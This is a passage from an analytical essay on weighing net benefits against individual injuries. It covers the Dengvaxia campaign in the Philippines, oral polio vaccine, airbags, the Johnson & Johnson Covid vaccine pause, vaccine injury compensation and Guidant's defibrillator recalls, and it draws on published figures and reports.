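Among children who had not previously been infected, 0.40% of those vaccinated developed severe dengue, compared with 0.17% of the controls. That is about one extra case for every 430 vaccinated children, a far higher rate than RotaShield's one in 10,000.

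The estimate is very uncertain, though. The interval from 0.47 to 12.56 is consistent with the vaccine halving the risk of severe dengue or multiplying it by twelve, so these figures alone don't establish that Dengvaxia harmed anyone in the licensed age group. The case for harm is stronger when the trials' younger children are included. For ages 2 to 16, the ratio for severe dengue was 2.87, with an interval of 1.09 to 7.61.

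The pattern also fits the proposed mechanism. About 0.47% of unvaccinated children with a past dengue infection developed severe dengue, 2.76 times the rate among unvaccinated children without one. Vaccination raised the rate among never-infected children to 0.40%, close to the risk they would have had after catching dengue once.

Sanofi announced the findings on 29 November 2017, and the Philippines suspended its programme. By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose.

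### The advisers' million children

WHO's working group met again that December. It estimated what would happen over five years if a country vaccinated a million children, 80% of whom had already had dengue:

| | Hospital admissions | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented among 800,000 previously infected children | 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Added among 200,000 never-infected children | 1,000 | 460 |
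| Net reduction | 11,000 | about 2,800 |

At the rates found in the trial results, the vaccine raises the risk of severe dengue by 0.23 percentage points for 200,000 children, causing 460 cases, and lowers it by about 0.4 points for the other 800,000, preventing about 3,200.

Where 70% of people had previously been infected, WHO's original threshold, the vaccine would still prevent about four severe cases for each one it caused. If the same risks held everywhere, it would cause as many severe cases as it prevented where about 37% had been infected. Judged by total severe cases, WHO's 2016 advice was therefore still sound after the new data.

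Some also argued that the 460 children lost less than the table suggests. If most of them would have caught dengue twice anyway, the vaccine only made them face the greatest danger sooner. Wilder-Smith and colleagues caution that this argument relies on a model that the trial data can neither confirm nor refute. They add that bringing forward a potentially fatal disease matters ethically even if the model is right. A child who has severe dengue at 11 instead of 25 may lose 14 healthy years.

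### Vaccinating everyone or testing first

The working group considered two ways to keep using the vaccine. A country could vaccinate every child in areas where surveys showed that more than 80% had already had dengue, or it could test each child and vaccinate only those with a past infection. The group clearly favoured testing, and WHO's advisers took the same position on 18 April 2018.

Part of the reason was moral. The group pointed out that nobody can predict which infants will have a bowel obstruction from a rotavirus vaccine, whereas the children who had never had dengue were "technically identifiable". A duty to do no harm might therefore require finding those children and withholding Dengvaxia from them.

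Rotavirus vaccination also has a known higher-risk group, infants who start it late. But they still benefit on balance, whereas a child who had never been infected with dengue could expect to be worse off with Dengvaxia, at least over the five years the trials covered.

The other reasons were practical. Few districts have a past-infection rate above 80% at age nine. Even the trial sites, chosen for their high rates of dengue, averaged about 76% among children aged 9 to 12. Rates also vary over short distances, so a country would have to survey many small areas to find the few that qualified. Most of its children would still get no vaccine. With individual testing, previously infected children in places with moderate dengue could also get the vaccine.

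The group also worried about trust. Under mass vaccination, parents would not know whether their own child was among those the vaccine endangered, and they might not accept a risk that a test could have avoided. Some vaccinated children would get severe dengue anyway because the vaccine isn't fully effective, and each case could damage confidence in other vaccines.

In 2018 no rapid test had been validated for screening people before vaccination, and laboratory tests were too slow for a large campaign. Waiting for a better test might have kept the vaccine out of mass programmes for years, leaving the previously infected majority without its protection. Any test would also make some errors. If it correctly identified 98% of the 200,000 never-infected children, 4,000 would still get the vaccine by mistake. At 80%, the number would be 40,000.

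With a good test, however, this option need not reduce the total benefit. At 98% specificity, the 4,000 mistaken vaccinations would cause about nine severe cases, compared with 460 if every child were vaccinated. Testing would then prevent as many severe cases overall as vaccinating everyone if the programme found and vaccinated 86% of previously infected children. Above 86%, it would prevent more severe cases and harm far fewer children. Below that level, perhaps because families refused the blood test or did not return for the result, protecting the minority would leave more children severely ill than vaccinating everyone.

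The net-safety argument clearly favoured Dengvaxia over no vaccine, but a third option was to use the vaccine in a safer way. Once that is possible, showing that mass vaccination is better than no vaccination doesn't justify mass vaccination. If the safer way is years off, mass vaccination may be justified in the meantime. The working group had no formula for deciding this, and noted that there was no consensus on how many cases a vaccine must prevent for each one it causes.

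In practice few places took up testing. Sanofi has since stopped making Dengvaxia, citing a lack of demand.

### What the vaccine probably did in the Philippines

Flasche and colleagues applied the trial results to the children the Philippines had already vaccinated. They assumed that 15% of these children, or about 125,000, had never had dengue. On that assumption, the programme would cut severe cases among vaccinated children by about 71% over five years, preventing about ten severe cases for each one it caused.

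Their estimates can be restated in terms of 340 severe cases that would have occurred without the vaccine. With it, about 100 occur:

- 51 are in previously infected children whom the vaccine failed to protect.
- 21 are in never-infected children who would have become severely ill anyway.
- 28 are in never-infected children who would otherwise have escaped severe dengue.

Those 28 are new victims, and a doctor at the bedside could not tell them from the other 72. The proportions are rough, because more than half the children had received only one or two doses and nobody knew whether a partial course carried the same risks. The trials recorded no deaths from dengue, so Flasche and colleagues could only speculate that deaths would follow the same pattern as severe cases.

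Filipinos widely blamed the vaccine for any severe dengue or death in a vaccinated child. Much of that blame must have been misplaced, especially early on. In the trials, the added risk appeared only about two years after the first dose, and Flasche and colleagues expected few of the extra cases within two and a half years of that dose. The first children vaccinated did not reach the two-and-a-half-year mark until October 2018, almost a year after the scare began.

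### Lost confidence and the outbreaks that followed

In 2015 the Philippines was among the ten countries with the most confidence in vaccines. In surveys by the Vaccine Confidence Project, a London research group, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018. The question was about vaccines in general, so the loss of confidence extended beyond the dengue vaccine.

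Measles outbreaks followed in 2018 and 2019, and the Philippines lost the polio-free status it had held for 19 years. *Messy but worth it*, an account of a project to rebuild trust, attributes both events to falling confidence and more frequent refusals. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a 2025 study of Philippine television coverage, uses slightly more cautious wording, describing the drop in vaccination after the scare as "facilitating" the outbreaks.

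First-dose measles coverage had been declining for years before November 2017, and any child who had missed a vaccine by then had missed it for some reason other than the Dengvaxia scare. The scare probably enlarged an existing pool of unprotected children, but the before-and-after surveys can't show by how much.

Any measles deaths that the scare helped cause belong in Dengvaxia's total harms, but neither the working group's table nor the estimates for the Philippines include them. The Philippines did experience something like the loss of trust that defenders of the RotaShield withdrawal had feared. But this doesn't show that withdrawing a vaccine protects trust. Trust collapsed after officials had suspended the programme, and Flasche and colleagues attribute the collapse to the suspension itself. Parents had also just learned that the campaign had exposed some children to a danger that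 experts had discussed before it began.

Confidence seemed to be recovering by 2020, according to the television study, before the Covid pandemic brought a long lockdown and a strict vaccine mandate. *Behavioural and social drivers of routine childhood immunization* reports that vaccination coverage is still well below the 95% target, though the pandemic and other obstacles also contributed to this.

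### The prosecutions

In 2019 the justice department found grounds to charge Janette Garin, who was health secretary when the campaign began, with reckless imprudence resulting in homicide. KFF's *Philippines DOJ To Charge Former Health Secretary, Other Health Officials* lists nine other health department officials facing the same charge. Arab News' *Philippines to charge Sanofi officials over dengue vaccination deaths* reported that prosecutors also planned to charge six Sanofi officials, whom they faulted for not monitoring vaccinated children closely enough.

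In January 2025 the department ordered prosecutors to withdraw 98 homicide counts against Garin and two others because it could not establish that the vaccine had caused the deaths. The children's relatives asked for the counts to be reinstated. But in April 2026 a Quezon City judge, Michael Ken de Jesus, refused to dismiss 35 homicide cases in which Garin was still among the accused, according to The Manila Times' *Dengvaxia trial looms after judge junks motions to dismiss case* (2026). His ruling cleared the way for a full trial.

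The defence had argued that these cases repeated eight that another judge had dismissed. De Jesus answered that although the policy was a single decision, any negligence recurred each time an unscreened child was injected. On this view each vaccinated child is a separate matter, whereas WHO's advisers had added up cases across a million children.

Proving what caused any one death will be hard, and Flasche and colleagues warn that their estimates cannot settle individual cases. If deaths follow the pattern of severe illness, the vaccine would be responsible for about 28% of dengue deaths among vaccinated children. The share would be 57% among those who had never been infected before vaccination, but few families could now prove that their child was in that group.

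In October 2026 the country's anti-graft court acquitted Garin and several other former officials in a separate corruption case over the purchase of the vaccine for about 3.55 billion pesos (Laqui, 2026, *Sandiganbayan acquits Garin in Dengvaxia vaccine case*). By December, Garin and other doctors had filed perjury complaints against Leachon, a health reform campaigner and critic of the vaccine, according to *Doctors file perjury raps vs Tony Leachon over Dengvaxia testimony* (Laqui, 2026).

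## Polio drops, airbags and a paused Covid vaccine: use that continued despite injuries

RotaShield was in use for 14 months, and the Philippine dengue vaccination campaign lasted less than two years. But American doctors routinely gave the oral polio vaccine for more than 35 years, although it paralysed eight or nine Americans in a typical year and officials had known about the paralysis almost from the start. Conspicuous injuries therefore don't always defeat the argument that a product should be used because it reduces total harm.

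### Oral polio vaccine

Most polio infections cause no symptoms, but between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 lead to paralysis. The United States had more than 20,000 paralytic cases in 1952. An injected vaccine made from killed virus arrived in 1955, and drops of weakened live virus largely replaced it in the early 1960s. By the middle of that decade, the country had fewer than 100 cases a year.

The weakened virus in polio drops multiplies in the gut, where it can regain some of its strength. Very occasionally, it paralyses the child who swallowed it or someone who catches it from that child. The 1997 edition of CDC's *Poliomyelitis Prevention in the United States* gives the risk as one case per 2.4 million doses overall and one per 750,000 first doses. RotaShield's risk of bowel obstruction was about 75 times the first-dose risk, but infants usually recovered from the obstruction. Of the 125 Americans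 with vaccine-caused polio between 1980 and 1994, 46 were healthy people who had caught the virus from others.

Americans last caught wild polio inside the country in 1979. For the next 20 years, the vaccine was the only domestic cause of the disease. Anyone who looked only at reported cases would have seen that the vaccine caused nearly all the polio in the country, but not how many cases it prevented.

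The alternative to the drops was the injection, which cannot cause polio, but the drops were cheaper and easier to give. They also produced stronger immunity in the gut, so a vaccinated child was less likely to pass on wild virus. The vaccine virus also spread to contacts of vaccinated children, which paralysed a few but immunised many others.

Hinman, Koplan and colleagues (1988), in *Live or inactivated poliomyelitis vaccine*, compared live vaccine drops with an inactivated injection in a model of 3.5 million children followed from birth to age 30. They expected 10.0 paralytic cases with the drops and 74.1 with the injection. The drops themselves would cause most of the 10 cases, while wild virus would cause all of the 74. The results therefore favoured the drops, which would injure some children, over the injection, which would injure none but leave more people exposed to the disease.

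Hinman and colleagues warned that this result depended heavily on how much wild virus Americans would be exposed to. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Options for Poliomyelitis Vaccination in the United States* (1996), 7.4 of the cases in the model came from the drops, which leaves 2.6 from wild virus. If wild cases rise and fall in proportion to exposure, the injection becomes the better choice once exposure falls to about a tenth of the assumed level.

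Exposure may already have been close to that. If the number of births is the same each year, 2.6 wild cases per generation of children means 2.6 a year across the country. The United States recorded six imported cases and no domestic ones in the 15 years from 1980 to 1994. The model's figure for wild virus seems to have been too high, so the country could perhaps have changed vaccines some years earlier.

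In 1977 and again in 1988, expert committees at the Institute of Medicine considered a change but advised keeping the drops as the main vaccine. The 1988 committee added that the country might stop using them if wild virus had disappeared and at least 90% of preschool children were immune, with no large gaps.

By 1995 the Americas were free of wild polio, and a workshop reconsidered whether the United States should keep using the drops. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, wanted to keep them for another three to five years because travellers could bring the virus back. He predicted three or four importations in five years. Ronald Gold, who favoured the injection, replied that imported virus in Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands had paralysed only people with little or no vaccination, whichever vaccine their country used. He asked whether the United States could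 go on accepting that the drops paralysed eight to ten people a year.

As a compromise, CDC's advisers recommended two injections followed by two doses of drops from 1997, and then injections alone from 2000. The drops' risk per dose had hardly changed since the 1980s. CDC said it made the change because this risk had become less acceptable as the danger from wild virus shrank.

Some officials had feared that extra injections would put parents off. The 2000 edition of CDC's *Poliomyelitis Prevention in the United States* reports no fall in vaccination coverage. In Oklahoma, 80% of children were up to date whether they had started with the injection or the drops. *Vaccine policy changes and epidemiology of poliomyelitis in the United States* counts 13 vaccine-caused cases during the three-year transition, all linked to the old schedule of drops alone. The last occurred in 1999. Henderson's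 importations caused no cases, at least up to 2003.

Elsewhere the drops stayed in use because they are better than the injection at stopping an outbreak, but that balance is now shifting too. In *Stanley Plotkin, MD, Discusses Scientific Progress and the Complexities of Public Health*, Plotkin, a veteran vaccine developer, notes that the drops now paralyse more people worldwide than wild virus does. He wants countries to use the injection as widely as possible.

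### Airbags

Airbags killed people in minor crashes that they should have walked away from, so investigators could often identify the individual victims, whereas people harmed by vaccines usually show up only as a difference between two rates. In 1996 The Spokesman-Review's *Smaller Women Victimized By Auto Air Bags* reported that airbags had killed 18 drivers in minor crashes since 1990, 15 of them women no taller than 5 feet 5 inches. Lee Franklin of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, said the drivers would have survived in a car without an airbag.

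Early airbags inflated with enough force to stop an adult who wasn't wearing a seat belt. That force could kill a child in the front seat or a short driver sitting close to the wheel. NHTSA acknowledged that by late 1996, passenger airbags had saved an estimated 164 people and killed 32 children.

Airbags shifted risk from older passengers to children. Passengers aged 13 and over were safer with an airbag, but NHTSA's analysis of preliminary data showed a higher risk of death for those aged 12 and under. These children were in much the same position as children who had never been infected with dengue and received Dengvaxia.

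For all occupants together, the benefit was much larger than the harm. NHTSA published running totals, and the 1997 figures below come from NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches*:

| Up to | Estimated lives saved | Known deaths caused | Lives saved per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1996 | 1,664 | 51 | 33 |
| November 1997 | 2,620 | 87 | 30 |
| October 2001 | 7,585 | 195 | 39 |
| April 2005 | 17,130 | 256 | 67 |

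A 1991 law required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. The regulator kept that requirement and tried to remove the danger in stages:

- It told parents to put children aged 12 and under in the back seat. This cost nothing and needed no new technology, unlike the blood test for Dengvaxia.
- In 1997 it allowed weaker airbags. Manufacturers had been proving that their airbags protected an unbelted occupant by crashing a car into a barrier, and NHTSA now accepted a sled test instead.
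- From January 1998, owners could apply for an on-off switch if they or a passenger belonged to one of four risk groups, according to CDC's *Approval of Installation of Air Bag On-Off Switches For Certain Motor-Vehicle Owners*. These covered people such as drivers who could not avoid sitting close to the wheel.
- In 2000 it required a new generation of airbags designed to be safer for children and small adults.

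Known deaths caused by airbags fell from 38 in 1998 crashes to 9 in 2003 crashes, even though far more cars had airbags by then. As of June 2012, no child was confirmed to have been killed by an airbag in any vehicle from model year 2004 or later, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NHTSA Extending Air Bag Deactivation Rule* (2012). The figures don't separate the effect of better airbags from the effect of moving children to the back seat. They also don't rule out that some unbelted adults died because airbags were weaker, since the total number of lives saved would have grown anyway as airbags spread.

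NHTSA's *Lower Powered Air Bags* points out that most of the people killed had worn no seat belt or worn it wrongly. That may have made the deaths easier for the public to accept, but consumer advocates did not blame the victims. In *Statement on NHTSA's AirBag Rule*, Claybrook (1997), president of the campaign group Public Citizen, called airbags one of the most important safety features in cars and blamed the deaths on manufacturers who had chosen badly flawed designs. She was comparing those designs with a well-designed airbag. On that view, saving 30 lives per death justifies having airbags but doesn't excuse the badly designed ones.

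### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and the FDA recommended that doctors pause use of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid vaccine. Six recipients had developed a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. About 6.8 million Americans had received the vaccine by then, according to Advisory Board's *Is the J&J vaccine 'pause' fueling vaccine hesitancy?* (2021).

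The pause gave investigators time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. Within days investigators had counted 15 cases, all in women, 13 of whom were under 50. Three of the women had died. The rate was 7 per million doses among women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million among older women.

MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, describe how CDC's advisers weighed a restart. A model estimated the effects of six months' further use at half the previous rate:

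| | All adults | Only people aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People receiving the vaccine | 9.8 million | 3.6 million |
| Covid deaths prevented | 586 to 1,435 | 54 to 257 |
| Clotting cases expected | 26 | 2 |

Restricting the vaccine to older people would prevent 24 clotting cases but save at least 500 fewer lives. The model also accounted for vaccinated people infecting fewer others, so some of the people saved faced no risk from the vaccine.

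For younger women, the vaccine's benefits exceeded its risks by only a small margin. Over one month, a million doses would prevent about 6 Covid deaths among them and cause 7 clotting cases. If one case in five was fatal, as in the first 15, the vaccine would cause one or two deaths. This comparison assumes that a woman who refuses this vaccine gets no other. But the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were available and had no reported cases of this syndrome, so a woman who could easily get one of those had little reason to accept the clotting risk.

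On 23 April the advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume use for all adults, with a warning about the clots. The four who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to women under 50. Supporters valued the vaccine because it needed only one visit and an ordinary refrigerator. Many local programmes had been using it for homeless people, housebound people and prisoners, who were hard to reach for a second dose.

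Use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine did not continue for long. In December 2021 the CDC advised people to choose Pfizer or Moderna instead, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another. As with polio, officials dropped the riskier product once a safer one could provide nearly all of the same benefit.

### What the pause did to public opinion

In SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, 47% of unvaccinated people who wanted a Covid vaccine would accept Johnson & Johnson's the day before the pause was announced, but only 19% would about a week later. The fall was similar among men and women and in every age group, though women under 50 faced almost all of the known risk. Demand for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines held steady or rose slightly.

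Respondents may have greatly overestimated the danger. The CDC's web page mentioned "a small number of reports" without saying how many. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed that text to two groups of unvaccinated adults and asked them to guess the number of cases. In the group with neutral or negative views of Covid vaccines, 69% guessed at least 100, as did 47% of the other group. Neither group was nationally representative. Still, about two-thirds of each group reported no change in their confidence in Covid vaccines generally.

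Two teams used interrupted time series to test whether the pause made people less willing to take any Covid vaccine. This method fits a trend to the period before an event and tests whether the level or slope changes afterwards, which helps researchers avoid mistaking an existing trend for an effect. YuLi Hsieh and colleagues at Harvard found no increase in overall hesitancy after the pause. However, CHDS's *COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* explains that they did find more concern about side effects, which suggests that some already hesitant people had gained a new reason to hesitate.

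Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, analysed answers from 56,193 unvaccinated people. The share who were hesitant had been rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause, rose by 0.4 points a day during it and then levelled off. Eager people were getting vaccinated and leaving the group, which increased the share of reluctant people among those who remained, so the rises don't mean that people were turning against vaccines.

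In one worrying exception, hesitancy among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents had been falling before the pause, rose during it, and then levelled off. An average for the whole population can hide such a change.

Interviewing the same people twice avoids the problem of a changing group. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that among 1,143 people who were unvaccinated before the pause and were interviewed again, attitudes were stable, with a modest shift in favour of vaccination. However, MacNeil and colleagues cite a CVS Health survey in which about half of unvaccinated respondents said they had become less likely to take any Covid vaccine. People tend to exaggerate when asked directly how an event changed their minds, so the repeat interviews are better evidence.

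The loss of confidence was therefore mostly confined to one product, unlike in the Philippines, where it spread to vaccines in general. Americans had two alternative vaccines and heard about the danger within weeks of the first cases, whereas Filipino parents learned of the danger to their children after more than 800,000 children had received the vaccine. Those differences may explain the contrast, but many others may too. The surveys can't show how Americans would have reacted if officials had kept using the vaccine without a pause and the clots had become known later.

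### Paying the injured

Continued use leaves the injured bearing a cost that everyone else benefits from. The United States deals with this for most routine vaccines through no-fault compensation, which pays injured people without proof that anyone was negligent. (Whether something similar could work for AI is a question for the discussion of approval standards.)

The scheme began as a response to lawsuits. In the early 1980s, many parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine after a television documentary linked it to brain damage. Later research largely failed to support the link, but by the mid-1980s some companies had stopped making the vaccine and doctors faced shortages. Regulators still wanted it used, and there was a strong argument that it prevented more harm than it caused. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and the compensation programme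 opened two years later.

The money comes from an excise tax on vaccines (Reiss 2026, *Vaccine injury compensation program*). The tax is 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25.

An injured person files a claim against the health department in the US Court of Federal Claims. A special master, a judicial officer who hears only these cases, decides it without a jury. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after a dose they must begin. For example, if a child with a normal immune system developed paralytic polio within 30 days of swallowing the oral vaccine, the law presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Someone whose injury isn't in the table must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

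Successful claimants can receive medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The programme usually pays claimants' lawyers even when a claim fails, provided the claim was reasonable. People must go through the programme before suing a manufacturer, and a 2011 Supreme Court ruling bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design.

By 2025 the programme had paid more than $5 billion on about 12,000 claims. Most recent payments are settlements in which the government does not concede that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of payments is a poor measure of injuries. The programme has lately compensated about one person per million doses. At the historical average of a little over $400,000 per person, that is roughly 40 cents a dose. When a vaccine's benefits are large, this cost is a weak reason not to compensate the people it injures.

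People injured by Covid vaccines had to use a much less generous scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress had created for emergencies. They had one year from vaccination to file, compared with three years from the first symptoms in the main programme. Health department staff decided the claims, and claimants could not appeal to a court. The scheme paid nothing for pain and suffering or for lawyers. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 claims about Covid vaccines and treatments and had paid a few dozen. Even the women who had clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, an injury that federal investigators had confirmed, had weaker rights than someone whose shoulder was injured by a flu shot.

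### The changes under Kennedy

Both schemes became part of a wider political fight in 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, took office as health secretary. That July he said the main programme was broken and accused it of protecting its fund at the expense of injured people.

Some supporters of vaccination share part of this complaint. The law allows only eight special masters, claims can take years, and Congress has not raised the $250,000 limit since 1986, although prices have roughly tripled. Reformers in both parties have proposed raising the limit, appointing more special masters and moving Covid vaccines to the main programme.

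Kennedy's critics worry that claims could exhaust the fund if he added common conditions that vaccines do not cause, such as autism, to the table. Manufacturers might then face the kind of lawsuits that led companies to stop making vaccines in the 1980s.

In October 2026 Kennedy launched a broader initiative on vaccine injuries. *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein) describes it as his latest step to reshape federal immunisation policy. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) lists a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects.

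Officials found the Johnson & Johnson clots quickly because doctors reported them, which is a good reason to improve reporting. But paying for reports will also bring in more reports of coincidental illnesses, so the total could rise even if vaccines had become no more dangerous. Investigators will have to compare the reports with the rate of illness among unvaccinated people, as they did with RotaShield.

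## Recalls of implanted defibrillators and AI-enabled medical devices

Stopping a vaccine programme protects everyone who has not yet had a dose. Recalling an implant is harder because the people at risk already have it inside them, and removing it takes another operation. In device regulation, a recall means correcting or removing a defective product already in use. An implant recall may consist only of a letter to doctors about what to watch for, and a software recall is often an update.

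In 2005 Guidant, an American maker of heart implants, defended not disclosing a fault in one of its defibrillators on the grounds that surgery to replace the devices was riskier than leaving them in. Many doctors replaced them anyway once the fault became public, and the results give some evidence on whether Guidant was right.

### The fault and what Guidant knew

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heartbeat through wires called leads and shocks the heart if it falls into a rhythm that would otherwise kill within minutes. In Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR, the insulation could deteriorate on a wire near where the leads plug into the device. The current meant for the heart could then short-circuit inside the device and damage the circuitry needed to deliver the shock. FDA (2005) warned that the devices gave no sign of impending failure and that no test could predict which ones would fail.

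Joshua Oukrop had a heart condition that put him at high risk of sudden death. He received his defibrillator in October 2001, according to *The controversy over Guidant's implantable defibrillators* (2005). On 14 March 2005, aged 21, he collapsed while cycling and died when the device short-circuited.

Guidant had known about the fault for about three years. *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006), a review that the company commissioned from 12 outside experts, describes how Guidant changed its manufacturing in April 2002 to fix the problem and made a second change that November. Its engineers stopped formally tracking the failures in April 2003 and resumed in November 2004, when the total had reached 21. The chief medical officer of the heart-rhythm division learned of the failures in March 2004, during a casual conversation with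 a sales representative at a conference.

The company did not warn doctors or patients. Its policy was to do so only if a device performed worse than expected or if the company could recommend a way to improve patients' outcomes. Its forecasts already allowed for some random failures, so even a fatal fault could count as expected performance.

Robert Hauser and Barry Maron, two Minneapolis doctors who had treated Oukrop, met Guidant officials in mid-May 2005 and learned that the company had fixed the fault in 2002. Both were angry, according to The New York Times' *New Report of Problems at Guidant* (2005), and they took their concerns to the press. Guidant wrote to doctors later that month, when the newspaper was about to publish the story. Myerburg and colleagues conclude that without the article, Guidant's own criteria would have led to neither a letter nor a recall.

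In June Guidant recalled the Prizm 2 DR and two Contak Renewal models with a similar fault. The panel gives these figures up to December 2005 for devices built before the first fix:

| | Prizm 2 DR | Contak Renewal 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices distributed | 26,000 | 16,000 |
| Confirmed failures | 32 (0.12%) | 35 (0.22%) |
| Deaths linked to those failures | 2 | 5 |
| Predicted failure rate | 0.10% to 0.24% | 0.72% to 1.83% |
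| Failures in laboratory tests of returned devices | 19 of 3,279 (0.58%) | 25 of 2,063 (1.21%) |

The confirmed failures are probably an undercount. When a patient with heart disease dies, the family may bury them without anyone examining the device. The laboratory failure rates are higher, but the returned devices were not a random sample and the tests deliberately provoked failures.

### Unused devices and the criminal case

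Guidant's argument about surgery applied only to devices that patients already had. In the year or so after the first fix, doctors implanted about 4,000 more of the old Prizm units, 1,300 of which Guidant shipped from its own stock. The alternative for those patients was a corrected device, implanted in the same operation at no extra surgical risk. At the predicted rates, 4 to 10 of the 4,000 old units would fail. By December 2005, the company had recorded no such failures among 18,000 units built after the second fix.

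Guidant did something similar with the Renewal. In August 2004 it stopped shipping the faulty version but let hospitals keep implanting the units they already had. The following January, an internal committee noted that "by the time statistical surety is reached", most or all of those units would be in patients, and a recall of unused stock would be moot. Waiting for better statistics therefore meant exposing more patients to the faulty device.

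Myerburg and colleagues believed that Guidant had reported the defects to the FDA as the rules required, but they relied on company documents without checking that they were complete. Federal prosecutors concluded otherwise, and Guidant pleaded guilty to criminal violations in April 2010, as the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems* announced.

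The following year a judge ordered Guidant to pay more than $296 million and placed it on probation for three years. The Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* describes how Guidant advised sales staff to tell doctors that "nothing was broken" with the Renewal. The company also falsely told the FDA that its design changes were not meant to correct a dangerous flaw. A regulator cannot check a company's estimates of harm if the company hides the facts, a problem that arose again with Cruise's driverless cars in 2023.

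James Allen, a patient who received one of the defective devices, later sued under a law that lets private citizens bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. The case settled for $30 million, and the Justice Department said Allen would receive $2.25 million of that.

### Whether replacing the devices did more harm

The best early evidence on the harms of replacing recalled defibrillators comes from Canada. Andrew Krahn, a heart specialist in London, Ontario, said that in autumn 2005 his centre saw three patients within a month with serious infections after having a recalled defibrillator replaced (Elrod, 2006, *Complication Rates Associated With ICD Generator Replacement*). One died when doctors removed the infected leads.

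*Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (Gould and Krahn, 2006) is a survey of 17 hospitals that had 2,915 patients with recalled defibrillators, not all of them made by Guidant. Doctors had replaced the device in 533 of these patients. Over an average follow-up of about three months, 43 of the 533 (8.1%) had complications. Thirty-one (5.8%) needed another operation, and two died after surgery to remove an infected device. Among all 2,915 patients, the defects behind the recalls had caused three known malfunctions and no injuries.

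These rates can be set against Guidant's failure forecasts. The estimates below assume that the share of future failures that are fatal will match the share among the confirmed ones:

| Per 10,000 patients | Failures or repeat operations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a Prizm 2 DR | 10 to 24 failures | about 1 |
| Keeping a Renewal 1 or 2 | 72 to 183 failures | 10 to 26 |
| Replacing the device, at the Canadian rates | 580 repeat operations | about 38 |

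For the Prizm, the case for leaving the device in is strong. Even if every failure were fatal, the highest forecast would mean 24 deaths, compared with 38 from replacement. However, the figure of 38 is based on two deaths, and chance alone makes anything from about 5 to 135 plausible. The cluster of infections that prompted the study may also have inflated the Canadian rates if those patients were among the 533.

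Whether to replace a Renewal is less clear. FDAnews' *Crucial to Informed Consent* (2006) reports that investigators at another hospital found a major complication rate of only 1.24% when replacing pacemakers and defibrillators. If deaths were lower in the same proportion, replacement there would kill about 8 patients in 10,000, which is still more than would die from keeping a Prizm but slightly fewer than from keeping a Renewal. Patients would also have faced some of the surgical risk later anyway, because every defibrillator needs replacing when its battery runs down.

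### Whether Guidant was entitled to decide

So Guidant was probably right that most patients should keep their Prizm, but that doesn't justify making the choice for them in secret. The figures are averages, and patients differ in how much they depend on the device. Someone whose defibrillator has already stopped a lethal rhythm has more to lose from a failure than someone who has never needed a shock. *Still Have a Recalled Defibrillator?* (Dr. Wes, 2006) quotes the Canadian finding that 45% of the patients who had a replacement had previously received an appropriate shock. Guidant didn't have the medical histories to judge which patients should keep the device, and their doctors couldn't judge without knowing about the fault.

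Guidant's estimates were also unreliable. In June 2005 it forecast that 0.20% to 0.59% of Renewals would fail over their lifetime. By September it forecast 0.72% to 1.83% for the devices still in patients, about three times as high. Outsiders can't correct an estimate that a company keeps to itself, and Guidant had a financial interest in a low figure. American sales of its heart-rhythm devices were $469 million in the third quarter of 2004 and $331 million in the same quarter of 2005, after the recalls.

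Guidant had reason to fear that doctors would overreact. Myerburg and colleagues cite a survey in which up to 30% of heart-rhythm specialists recommended replacing a defibrillator whose malfunction rate was just 1 in 10,000. In another survey, of 37 doctors, the average share of recalled devices removed ranged from 24% to 39% across five product groups. Patients were sometimes less quick to choose surgery. When Medtronic, a rival manufacturer, warned of a battery fault that might affect 0.2% to 1.5% of one model, about 15% of the 87,000 patients had theirs replaced, according to The New York Times' *Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (2005).

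Disclosure can therefore cause deaths, and a company is right to worry about that. But Guidant could have published the fault together with the surgical risks and advised most patients to keep the device, as it eventually did. Secrecy also kept doctors from taking precautions that added no surgical risk, such as choosing a corrected model for a new patient.

The panel went further and advised that failure statistics should "under no circumstances" override the risk of a preventable death. This is a sensible rule for telling patients about defects, but it would backfire as a rule for replacing devices, because removing every Prizm to prevent one death per 10,000 patients would probably cause several others.

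### How the FDA decides what to do with a flawed device

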